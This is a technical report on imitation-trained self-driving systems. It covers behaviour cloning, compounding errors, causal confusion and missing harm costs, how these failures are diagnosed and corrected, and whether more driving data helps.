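# Imitation-Trained Driving Systems in Rare Hard Cases, and How Failures on the Road Are Corrected

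## How cars learn to drive by imitation, and what makes a case hard

An imitation-trained driving system is software that learned to drive a car from recordings of people driving. Engineers collect the recordings from cars with cameras and other sensors, then train a neural network to reproduce what the drivers did. This is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. It was first used in cars in the late 1980s, and most learned driving systems still begin with it, though few of the best-known ones rely on imitation alone. Imitation works well in ordinary traffic, which makes up most of the recordings, but less well in situations that drivers seldom meet, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Engineers call these situations the long tail. Each kind is rare, but there are a great many kinds, and together they matter for safety.

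### From a recording to a driver

Engineers first cut the recordings into segments, often 10 seconds long, and pick a moment in each to stand for "now". The situation consists of the sensor data up to that moment, along with the car's speed and its route instruction. The action is what the human did over the next few seconds, recorded either as steering and braking or, more often, as a series of points along the car's path. Nobody has to label the right answer by hand, because the human driver's action is used as the answer.

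A network trained on such pairs becomes a policy, a learned rule that maps what the car perceives to what it does. The simplest way to get one is behaviour cloning, which treats driving as a prediction problem: given the situation, predict the expert's action. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded pairs, $o_i$ is the situation in pair $i$ (the "observation"), and $a_i$ is the action the human took in it. The policy is $\pi$, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. $\pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the human's action in that situation. Training repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to raise the average.

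Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the recorded driver brakes. A policy that gave braking a probability of 0.8 scores $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ on that example, while one that gave it 0.01 scores about $-4.6$, because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of how developers refine these systems, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the objective more generally as a loss that measures the gap between the policy's output and the expert's. Models built on a language-model backbone express a path as tokens, symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and their usual cross-entropy loss is the formula above with the sign reversed. Other planners predict coordinates and are trained with a penalty for distance from the recorded path. If the penalty is squared distance, the objective is also the same, provided the policy's uncertainty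 follows a bell curve of fixed width. That assumption can fail badly when there is more than one good path. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the single path with the lowest average squared error runs into the obstacle.

The training objective is an average, so a situation that appears in one segment out of 10,000 supplies only one ten-thousandth of its terms. The objective also doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so a distance penalty is the same for a half-metre error on an empty road as for one beside a cyclist.

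Once trained, the policy repeatedly takes in the latest sensor data, plans a path for the next few seconds, and has the car follow the first fraction of it before planning again. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that the system built by Wayve, a British company, does this ten times a second, processing tens of millions of numbers each time. The part of a driving system that chooses the path and speed is called the planner. In some cars, the planner is a separate module that receives a list of nearby objects from a perception module. In an end-to-end model, a single trainable network turns sensor data into a planned path.

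This cycle also separates driving from prediction. An open-loop test only compares the planned path with the recorded human path, so the plan never changes what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect the situations it then faces. Log replay falls between the two. It is a simulation in which the policy steers its own car while other road users repeat their recorded movements. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes driving models, gives the example of a lane change in which the car in the next lane may keep to its recorded course when a real driver would have responded. Behaviour cloning trains the policy open-loop, but driving is closed-loop, so small errors can grow once the policy is steering.

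The main alternative is reinforcement learning, training by trial and error to increase a reward. A reward is a number that scores behaviour, for instance by adding points for progress and subtracting them for a collision, for leaving the road or for harsh braking. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta}}\left[G(\tau)\right],\qquad G(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{t}$$

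where $\tau$ is a stretch of driving, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The important symbol is the small $\tau\sim\pi_{\theta}$. It means that the average runs over driving the policy did itself, mistakes included, where behaviour cloning averages over driving a human did. The price is that somebody has to write the reward, and a place has to exist where the policy can crash harmlessly. Yang and colleagues give one reason to pay it: two paths can lie equally close to the expert's while one is smooth and the other full of needless braking.

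### From ALVINN to the systems of 2026

The first well-known car to steer by neural network was ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. NVIDIA revived the idea in 2016 with DAVE-2, a larger network that turned camera images directly into steering. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) credits the two systems with showing that a network could replace hand-written driving rules, but adds that both struggled in rare situations and unfamiliar surroundings. Later designs such as UniAD restored the intermediate steps of detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning, but kept them within a single trainable system. The newest systems borrow from language models and image generators, and some can generate possible continuations of a scene. Wayve was already using reinforcement learning in 2018, according to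 its chief executive, Alex Kendall. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he recalled that the company's internal simulator for it was a network of 100,000 parameters, whose picture of the road ahead measured 30 by 3 pixels.

Current systems combine these methods, and few prominent ones rely on imitation alone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is the furthest from pure imitation. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on manual driving data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. It trains the driving model with reinforcement learning in simulation. Separate software in the car checks each path the model proposes before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully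 Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes this software, which is partly learned, as a backstop that tests plans against physical limits and traffic law.

Tesla reports using both imitation and other training methods for its driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval for FSD, describes a network that learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving. The release notes for version 14.3, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, also list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage, new rewards for handling small animals, and training on hard traffic-light examples from customers' cars. Version 15 began to reach customers on 21 November 2026. Its release notes, given in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), add a vision component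 trained on millions of internet videos, which is neither imitation of driving nor reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA sells parts and software to carmakers. Its open model Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA refined it with reinforcement learning after its initial training. Such further training on selected data is called post-training. NVIDIA offers the model mainly as a teacher for smaller models that fit in a vehicle. Waymo also trains large teacher models and then trains compact models to learn from them. The process therefore also ends with a kind of imitation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a parallel safety system of conventional design.

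Wayve's use of reinforcement learning is unclear. Kendall described one end-to-end network, human training data and learned simulators of the world, but the only reinforcement learning he mentioned was the 2018 experiment. He was also sceptical of adding hand-written rules to a learned driver, and said such systems often get "the worst of both worlds". Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, takes nearly the opposite view in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has a larger driverless record to support its view, but both men were defending their own product, and neither compared the same network with and without the extra check.

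### Three meanings of "hard"

People who work on these systems call a situation hard for three different reasons. It may be rare in the training data. It may be dangerous if the car mishandles it. Or a particular planner may be likely to get it wrong. Xu and colleagues keep the three apart in a formula for how much a recorded scenario $s$ is worth as training material:

$$V(s)=w_r\,R(s)+w_u\,U(s\mid\theta)+w_d\,D(s\mid\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$$

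$R(s)$ measures physical risk, $U(s\mid\theta)$ measures how unsure the current model is about the scenario, and $D(s\mid\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$ measures how far the scenario lies from the training data. The three $w$'s are weights that the developer chooses. The formula condenses ideas from many earlier papers and is better read as a way to organize them than as a tested method. Risk depends only on the scenario, while distance also depends on the training data, and uncertainty also depends on the model, so it changes with every retraining.

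Wayve's driving in new countries shows that a system can stay safe on unfamiliar streets. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the company's measures of safety and comfort were almost the same in every country where it drove. The system did worse at interpreting signs and local rules. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of extra data to bring performance within 10 percent of its best.

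Pedestrian crossings, by contrast, are common, and a mistake at one can be deadly, but most are not difficult. Tesla recorded a 99.7 percent pass rate at crossings on fixed test routes in six European cities. None of the failures met Tesla's definition of a safety-critical event.

Parking can be difficult for a car without being very dangerous, because a car that hesitates at walking pace seldom hurts anyone. Electrek reports that before version 14.3, a Tesla could enter a car park and hesitate between spaces. This annoyed owners, and Tesla trained its system to avoid it.

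A case can be rare, dangerous and difficult at once. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, with the lanes around it clear. The event is extremely rare, and driving past could be dangerous. Whether it is difficult depends on the planner. A planner with information only about free space will identify an open lane. Waymo's model also has a component trained to interpret scenes using general knowledge of the world, which can lead the car to turn around or take another route. The example shows a weakness in using uncertainty as a proxy for difficulty, because a planner that identifies an open lane may assign high confidence to the wrong decision.

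In the rest of this report, a hard case is one of the third kind, a situation in which a given driving system is much more likely than usual to fail. Rarity is one common reason a case is hard, and the more dangerous a case is, the more urgently it needs fixing.

### Supervised and driverless cars

How a developer learns of failures depends on who is responsible for the driving. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system on the driving automation scale set by SAE International, an engineering body. The car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road, stays responsible and steps in when necessary. A driverless Level 4 car does all of this itself, but only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and times in which it is allowed to drive.

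The level describes how duties are divided between the driver and the system and, as Tesla points out in its European dossier, does not measure skill. The same software can run both in cars that need a driver and in cars that don't. Tesla's version 15 brings its robotaxi software to customers' cars, but techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* reports that those cars must still join Tesla's permitted zones and fleet management before they can run without a driver.

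Supervised cars produce a signal that driverless cars lack, the takeover, in which a human takes control from the system. A takeover marks a moment when somebody thought the car was about to do something wrong, and the data from the next few seconds show what that person did instead. Each takeover therefore provides a new situation-action pair, often from situations the policy handles poorly. Takeovers are also ambiguous, because the driver may have been impatient or cautious, and nobody can observe what the car would have done otherwise. Supervised miles are plentiful, more than 6.5 billion for FSD by Tesla's count, but drivers choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla concedes that its fleet figures do not adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day.

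When a driverless car makes a mistake, there is no driver in the car to correct it. Waymo argues that this exposes situations a human supervisor would handle without noticing. The argument is sound but limited, and Waymo has a stake in it because it has the most driverless miles. Without a driver to show what the car should have done, the developer has to find the mistake in the logs or in rider complaints and then work out a better action.

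Correction follows the same steps with either kind of feedback. A person or program detects that the car drove badly, and engineers diagnose why. The car may have failed to detect the pedestrian, detected her but predicted her movement wrongly, or predicted it correctly but chosen a poor path. Engineers correct the fault, usually with new training examples, heavier weight on old ones or a changed reward, and sometimes with an ordinary software fix. They test the new version on the case that failed, similar cases and a broad sample of everyday driving, because an update can cause a regression, a failure in a case that used to work. They then release it to the cars, sometimes as the remedy in a safety recall. Finally, they check whether the failure has become less frequent on the road, which can take millions of miles if the event is rare.

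## Diagnosing why an imitation-trained driver fails

When an imitation-trained car clips a kerb or brakes too late, the log shows what the car did but rarely why. Three faults can cause the same failure. Small errors may have grown while the policy was steering. The policy may have relied on a cue that accompanied the right action in the recordings without causing it. Or training may have penalized dangerous errors no more than harmless ones. A remedy for one of these faults can make another worse, so it helps to tell them apart before retraining.

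### Errors that grow

Good drivers rarely drift far from their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back. A cloned policy that makes a small error therefore reaches a situation its training barely covered, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, put a limit on the damage in 2010. Divide a drive into $T$ steps and charge a cost between 0 and 1 for each step driven badly. Let $e$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in a situation the expert reached. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. The policy makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, because it must get the earlier $t-1$ steps right. Now assume the worst, that the policy never recovers and every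 step from then on costs 1. That is $T-t+1$ steps. The expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\ \le\ e\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\ =\ \frac{eT(T+1)}{2}\ \le\ eT^{2}$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first error, and the other from the number of steps lost afterwards.

The bound on the extra cost changes if the policy trains on situations it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measured $e$ in those situations. In their proof, the expert first drives the whole way, and then the policy takes over one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most $u$ times the chance of a disagreement, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from there on. After $T$ handovers, the extra cost is at most $uTe$. If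 the expert can correct any mistake immediately, $u$ is 1 and the bound is $Te$.

A 10-second segment at 15 steps a second has $T = 150$. If the error rate $e$ is 0.001, $eT^2$ is 22.5 steps, or 1.5 seconds of bad driving, and $eT$ is 0.15 steps, or 0.01 seconds.

The bound of 22.5 steps, however, is a worst case. The exact sum in the derivation is 10.8 steps, so about half of the 22.5 comes from loose approximations in the algebra, and the rest depends on the car never recovering. The lower figure of 0.15 is optimistic. If the expert needs a full second to undo a mistake, $u$ is about 15 and the bound rises to 2.25. If nobody could undo the mistake, $u$ approaches $T$ and the advantage disappears. This is true of many hard cases, such as when a car at speed is already too close to a pedestrian to have any good action left.

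### The dispute over how fast errors grow

Theorists disagree about how much of this growth is avoidable, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

Rajaraman and colleagues assumed a finite list of situations in which what is learned in one does not carry over to another. With $|S|$ situations and $N$ demonstrations, they proved that every learning method loses at least on the order of $|S|T^2/N$ in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the expert for advice while it drives. This is consistent with the $uTe$ bound, because in the worst case mistakes are irreversible. They also found that a learner that knows in advance how the world responds to each action can reduce the $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$ or better when the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always acts the same way in the same situation.

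Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, objected that real networks use the same weights at every step, so what they learn at one step does carry over to others. They studied behaviour cloning with the usual logarithmic objective and asked how likely the policy and the expert are to disagree anywhere in a drive. This probability is the same whichever of them is driving, because the two drives are identical up to the first disagreement, so it can be measured on the expert's drives. With enough demonstrations the probability becomes small, and it doesn't grow with the length of the drive, $T$. A disagreement can add at most $T$ to the total error, so the total grows linearly with $T$, and asking the expert for advice brings no general improvement.

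The result requires a deterministic expert and a network that can represent that expert exactly. If the network can only approximate the expert, error can again grow with the square of the run's length, depending on how one measures the mismatch. In the paper's experiments, varying the length of runs from 50 to 500 steps made little difference for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, but a toy car dodging obstacles on a grid did slightly worse on longer runs.

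Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, pointed out that both analyses count a disagreement as all or nothing. Steering angles are continuous, so a policy that steers 2.01 degrees where the human steered 2.00 counts as disagreeing, which makes $e$ effectively 1 and the bounds useless. They measured the size of the error instead, and constructed problems in which the error while driving is at least on the order of $1.05^T$ times the error on the training data, up to a ceiling. At 150 steps that is a factor of about 1,500.

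Their construction has two possible vehicles, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilize the other. The recordings don't reveal which vehicle the learner has. If the learned policy is smooth and simple, the error grows even though both vehicles settle by themselves after a disturbance. If the vehicle does not settle by itself, every method that learns from recordings alone fails in the worst case. But if the recordings are well spread around the expert's usual path, plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem.

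None of these sets of assumptions fits a car exactly. Treating situations as unrelated is too pessimistic, because one junction resembles another. Shared weights are realistic, and planners that output tokens do train with the logarithmic objective. But it is unrealistic to assume a deterministic expert that the model can represent perfectly, because human drivers vary and react to things that cameras miss. The assumption of continuous actions fits planners that output coordinates. Using tokens only partly avoids the difficulty with continuous actions, because rounding a path to the nearest token introduces a small error that can grow.

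Stability is a mixed case because nothing in a car's mechanics corrects a heading error, but the resulting drift is steady rather than exponential. A car pointing 2 degrees away from its lane at 10 metres a second moves sideways about 35 centimetres every second, and a policy that responds to lane markings will usually correct this. The factor of 1,500 is therefore better read as a warning about what recordings alone can't guarantee than as a prediction of how ordinary cars behave.

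Action chunking, a common technique, changes this result. The policy predicts several actions and carries them all out before using new sensor data. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that if a vehicle settles by itself, long enough chunks keep the driving error within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the drive. The error grows when a slightly wrong policy makes frequent corrections, and chunks make those corrections less frequent. The guarantee requires the car to execute the whole chunk, so it doesn't cover a planner like Wayve's, which predicts several seconds ahead but replans ten times a second.

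Chunks also slow the car's reactions. At 50 km/h, a car that executed eight-step chunks at 15 steps a second would travel about 7 metres before it could respond to a pedestrian. For vehicles that don't settle by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend disturbing the expert's controls in some of the recordings while logging the action the expert intended, so that the data include recoveries. This is easier in a simulator than with a person driving in traffic.

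### Growing errors in driving models

The clearest recent evidence comes from an ordinary maneuver, turning at a junction. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading end-to-end models on 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild real recorded scenes and let the model drive. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used test that grades plans at or near recorded positions, and 86 to 95 percent of their plans for turns succeeded there. When the six models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 36 percent on average, while replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100 percent.

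Gao and colleagues measured the effect directly for one model. At recorded positions inside junctions, the model's planned path was more than a metre from the human path in 2 to 3 percent of frames. When the model drove on from positions it had reached itself, the figure was 12 percent.

In one simulator, the failing drives diverged from the successful ones inside the junction, where a heading error of a few degrees went largely uncorrected. The researchers had started each turn from eight slightly different positions, but the initial errors in heading and speed had disappeared by the time the car was 10 metres from the junction. Most models also completed straight stretches of road. This pattern is narrower than the textbook account, in which any error can snowball, and it suggests looking for growing errors wherever the car has little time to correct itself.

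Two interventions confirmed the diagnosis. On turns that the models otherwise passed, moving the car 5 centimetres sideways at the junction entry caused only 1 failure in 176 runs. Rotating it by 4 degrees made it fail between a fifth and a third of those turns, though the harmful direction differed between models. In the reverse test, the researchers rotated the plans in 71 failed turns to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions rescued 3.

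A simpler check is to compare the situations a policy meets when it drives with those in its training data. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) does this for SimLingo, a camera-based driving model. It compares time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course. These times were much lower when SimLingo drove in simulation than in its training data. This establishes a distribution shift but can't show that the shift caused any particular crash.

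Training the policy on situations it reaches through its own driving helped. Gao and colleagues started from an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19 percent of turns in one simulator. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51 percent, and a further stage that included the policy's own driving raised it to 76 percent. Leaving out the examples from its own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators tested.

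A related remedy for growing errors did not work. The team pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the policy to return. The retrained policy recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a copy trained equally long without the new data. But it did no better on undisturbed turns, and in one simulator its pass rate was 17 percentage points below the copy's. It had learned to return by relying on the route line from the navigation input, which in one of the simulators lies metres off the lane at corners. Of 12 turns there that the original policy had driven cleanly, the retrained policy drove 2 cleanly, and 11 once the researchers supplied an accurate route.

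### Cues that only happen to fit

An imitation-trained driver can learn to rely on a cue that accompanies the human driver's action but doesn't cause it, an error researchers call causal confusion. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A camera inside the car records the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian the driver is braking for.

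Suppose a 10-second segment contains one three-second stop. At 15 steps a second, a policy that brakes exactly when the brake light is on is wrong at two of the 150 steps, once when braking starts and once when it ends. It scores 98.7 percent in an open-loop test. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

Removing the light would not solve the problem, because speed and recent movement carry similar information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common version of the problem, in which a policy that receives several past frames infers its own previous action and repeats it. The extra input improves the policy's predictions but worsens its driving, a combination odd enough to help with diagnosis.

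De Haan and colleagues found this pattern in another team's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's past path as input predicted the expert better on data kept out of training than a policy without this input. But it drove only 54 percent as far, needed more than twice as many interventions, and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

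In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested them in empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. Some policies stopped too often and then had trouble starting again, which the researchers called the inertia problem. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded 15 times a second, contributes 450 examples of staying still at zero speed and about one of moving off, so zero speed becomes an excellent predictor of staying still.

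Their remedy was to also train the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encourages it to use the traffic light and the free road ahead, but no method they tested handled dense traffic reliably. They also found that the same training method could produce noticeably better or worse drivers depending on the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples. An engineer who suspects a bad cue should therefore train a few copies before drawing conclusions.

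Causal confusion has persisted through several generations of models. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) still calls it a persistent challenge and lists remedies such as randomly hiding the car's past motion during training. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) tests policies in CARLA with icons tied to the expert's action overlaid on each camera frame. The icons don't affect the traffic, so a policy that drives worse with them must have been using them.

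The expert can also introduce misleading cues. In simulation, developers often replace the human driver with a program that reads the simulator's internal data. This expert brakes for a pedestrian behind a van before any camera could detect her. The learner's image shows only the van, so the learner has to associate the braking with something visible. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) similarly treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of both the braking and the dashboard light.

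Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tested how much this matters. They removed road users outside the learner's camera view from the expert's input, made the expert slow down at night and in heavy rain, and had it leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning. The network and the amount of data stayed the same. On routes of about 2 kilometres, the learner's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On routes of about 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The restricted expert drove no better than before, so better expert driving doesn't explain the learner's improvement. This fault should be milder in recordings of human drivers, who also can't see road users hidden behind other vehicles. It will still occur, since a driver may respond to a siren or a pedestrian's glance that the camera doesn't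 capture.

After this change the policy still steered hard towards the next navigation point, sometimes straight through traffic in the neighbouring lane. Nguyen and colleagues let the network combine that point with the camera data earlier and gave it three points instead of one, which raised the score on the long routes to 42.1. But the car now left its route more often, because steering towards the point had also been pulling it back after it drifted, which had hidden its growing errors.

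Engineers can test whether a policy relies on a suspected cue by changing only that cue, such as by masking the dashboard, randomizing the reported speed or shifting the route line, and measuring how far the plan moves. When Gao and colleagues shifted the route by 1.75 metres, the plan of the policy trained to recover from pushes moved by 38 percent of the shift, twice as far as the comparison copy's plan. Unlike growing errors, reliance on the wrong cue shows up at recorded positions, as long as the test covers the right moments. For braking, that means scoring the frames where braking begins separately from the many frames where it continues.

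### No notion of harm

The imitation objective measures only distance from the expert, so a policy can drive close to the expert's path, use sensible cues and still hurt someone. Ross and colleagues distinguish the true cost of an action, $C$, which the learner may never observe, from the loss that training minimizes, $\ell$.

If the recorded driver passed a pedestrian on a narrow street with 25 centimetres to spare, a car following a planned path 30 centimetres closer to her would hit her, while a path 30 centimetres farther away would give her more room. A squared-distance penalty assigns both paths the same loss, $0.3^2 = 0.09$, as it would for a 30-centimetre deviation on an empty road.

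In a hypothetical set of 100 segments, one contains the pedestrian. Policy A is 30 centimetres off in ten empty-road segments and exact in the rest, for an average loss of 0.009. Policy B is exact in every segment except the one with the pedestrian, where it is 30 centimetres off, towards the pedestrian, for an average loss of 0.0009. B's loss is a tenth of A's, so training selects B over A.

Multiplying the loss in the pedestrian's segment by more than ten would reverse the ranking. It would also penalize the deviation that gave her more room more heavily, because the weight applies to every error in the segment, whether or not it is dangerous. To distinguish safe deviations from dangerous ones, the objective needs a term for clearance or collision, which reward-based training adds.

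The evidence for this fault is less direct than for the other two. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at junctions made it fail up to a third of the turns, even though the rotation didn't change its position and a penalty on position at that moment would have been zero. Distance is therefore a poor guide to consequences, although those failures mostly involved leaving the road rather than hitting people. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related danger. An expert that knows every vehicle's exact speed can pass safely with very little room, but the same path is unsafe for a learner that copies it with ordinary inaccuracy.

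Adding a measure of harm does not fix the other faults. Two models in the junction tests, DrivoR and AutoVLA, were trained with rule-based path scores but still passed only 13 to 54 percent of turns, depending on the simulator. Gao and colleagues note that such training mostly takes place at recorded positions.

The mechanism suggests a test for the cause of a failure, although none of these studies tried it in this form. For segments that ended in contact or a near miss, an evaluator can measure how far the plan was from the human path just before the event. If those errors are no larger than the policy's errors elsewhere, and fall towards the hazard about as often as away from it, the policy is imitating as well as it usually does and the training objective is at fault. Unusually large errors suggest that errors grew over time, that the policy relied on a bad cue, or that the training data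 had too few similar examples.

### Choosing a test

An engineer starts with the check that takes the least work, which is to place the policy at the recorded positions just before the failure and examine its plan. A good plan suggests that errors grew while the car was driving itself. If the plan is already bad, the engineer alters the suspected cues one at a time, then compares the size of the error with the available clearance.

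Only the check at recorded positions works directly on logs from the road. Engineers can't repeat the same traffic at a real junction with the car rotated by 4 degrees, so most of these tests need a simulator that can rebuild the scene. Nearly all the driving evidence above also comes from simulators. The software that follows the planned path can also cause failures. When Gao and colleagues replaced that controller in one simulator, their policy passed only half as many turns, although the policy was unchanged.

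| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy plans well at recorded positions but leaves the road when it drives; small changes in the start decide the outcome | Growing errors | Rotate the car slightly on a turn it passes; cancel its heading error on a turn it fails | Train on situations the policy reaches itself; add recoveries, then check undisturbed driving too |
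| More input improves prediction but worsens driving; the car brakes late or won't restart | Misleading cue, often speed or past motion | Hide or randomize the input in an unchanged scene; score the start of braking separately | Hide the input at random in training; train the network to estimate speed from the image |
| The car steers at a navigation point or follows a faulty route line | Too much reliance on the route | Shift the route and measure how far the plan moves | Supply several route points and combine them with camera data earlier |
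| The car brakes for no visible reason, or copies margins too tight for its own accuracy | Expert with more information than the learner | Check whether the learner's sensors could detect what the expert reacted to | Restrict the expert to what the learner can detect; widen its margins |
| Errors of ordinary size end in contact where clearance is small | No cost for harm | Compare the size and direction of errors near hazards with those elsewhere | Add a term for clearance or collision; raise the weight of dangerous segments |

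## Deciding whether more driving data will help

A policy may handle a situation badly because it has seen too few examples of it. A developer can then record more driving of all kinds or look specifically for situations the policy handles badly. General collection is simple but yields mostly ordinary driving. Targeted collection needs far fewer recordings, but the developer has to know what to look for and be able to find it. The evidence favours targeted collection when the developer can identify the weakness. The evidence that either method makes a car safer is weaker, because most studies measured only how closely the policy's path matched a human's.

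### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explained why huge amounts of ordinary driving can teach a network little about crashes. Training follows a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each number in the network. The computer estimates the gradient by averaging over samples of driving. Let $X_i$ be what sample $i$ contributes for one of those numbers, and let $B$ be the set of rare, safety-critical samples, which make up a fraction $p$ of the total. Assume that ordinary samples contribute zero on average. There are then two ways to estimate the true gradient $\mu$:

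$$\hat\mu_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i,\qquad \hat\mu_{\text{rare}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i\,\mathbb{I}_B(i)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}_B(i)$ is 1 for a rare sample and 0 for any other. Both estimates are right on average, but the first is noisier, because the ordinary contributions never cancel exactly in a finite batch. To find out how much noisier, Liu and Feng assumed that a sample's squared gradient doesn't depend on whether the sample is rare, so that $\mathbb{E}[X^2\,\mathbb{I}_B]=p\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]$. The per-sample variances then satisfy

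$$\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}=p\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mu^2\ \le\ p\left(\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mu^2\right)=p\,\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$$

The inequality holds because $\mu^2 \ge p\mu^2$, so using all the data makes the variance at least $1/p$ times as large. If one sample in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large.

Suppose one sample in a million is rare, and gradients have a typical size of 1 in both groups but average 0.5 in the rare group and 0 in the ordinary group. The true gradient is then 0.0000005. Averaging over everything, it takes about 4 trillion samples, or 11 billion hours of driving in 10-second segments, before the random error shrinks to that size. With the ordinary samples' gradients set to zero, it takes about 4 million samples, or 11,000 hours, and about four of those samples are rare.

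The second method still requires searching 4 million recordings to find the four rare events. It only excludes the other recordings from the calculation. The theorem therefore supports sorting data more than it supports buying data.

The assumption about squared gradients is doubtful for most of training. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the beginning of training, when the network's random initial values dominate. Once the network has mastered ordinary driving, ordinary examples produce small gradients and the cases it still gets wrong produce large ones. If the gradients from rare cases are 100 times as large as those from ordinary ones, the factor of a million falls to about 100.

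By contrast, the assumption that ordinary driving contributes nothing on average is false at the start of behaviour cloning, when the network has everything to learn from it, and becomes roughly true only later. The two assumptions are therefore unlikely to hold at the same stage of training, so the factor of $1/p$ is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

Deciding what counts as rare is also hard. Liu and Feng point out that the network needs examples of near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Most of a crash recording may be uneventful until another driver swerves, so the uneventful seconds belong with the ordinary data.

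### What happens as datasets grow

Measurements from three companies show that more data brings a policy's path closer to a human driver's, with diminishing returns. Results were mixed on whether more data also makes the policy drive better.

The carmaker Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences collected about 4 million demonstrations, or 30,000 hours of driving, and sorted them into 23 scenario types. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained the same model on amounts from 10,000 demonstrations up to the full set. Path error, the average distance between the planned and the human path, followed a power law:

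$$Y=0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$$

Here $X$ is the number of demonstrations and $Y$ is the normalized error. Doubling the data cuts the error by 12 percent. Halving the error takes about 40 times as much data ($2^{1/0.188}$), which would be 1.2 million hours if we start from Li Auto's 30,000.

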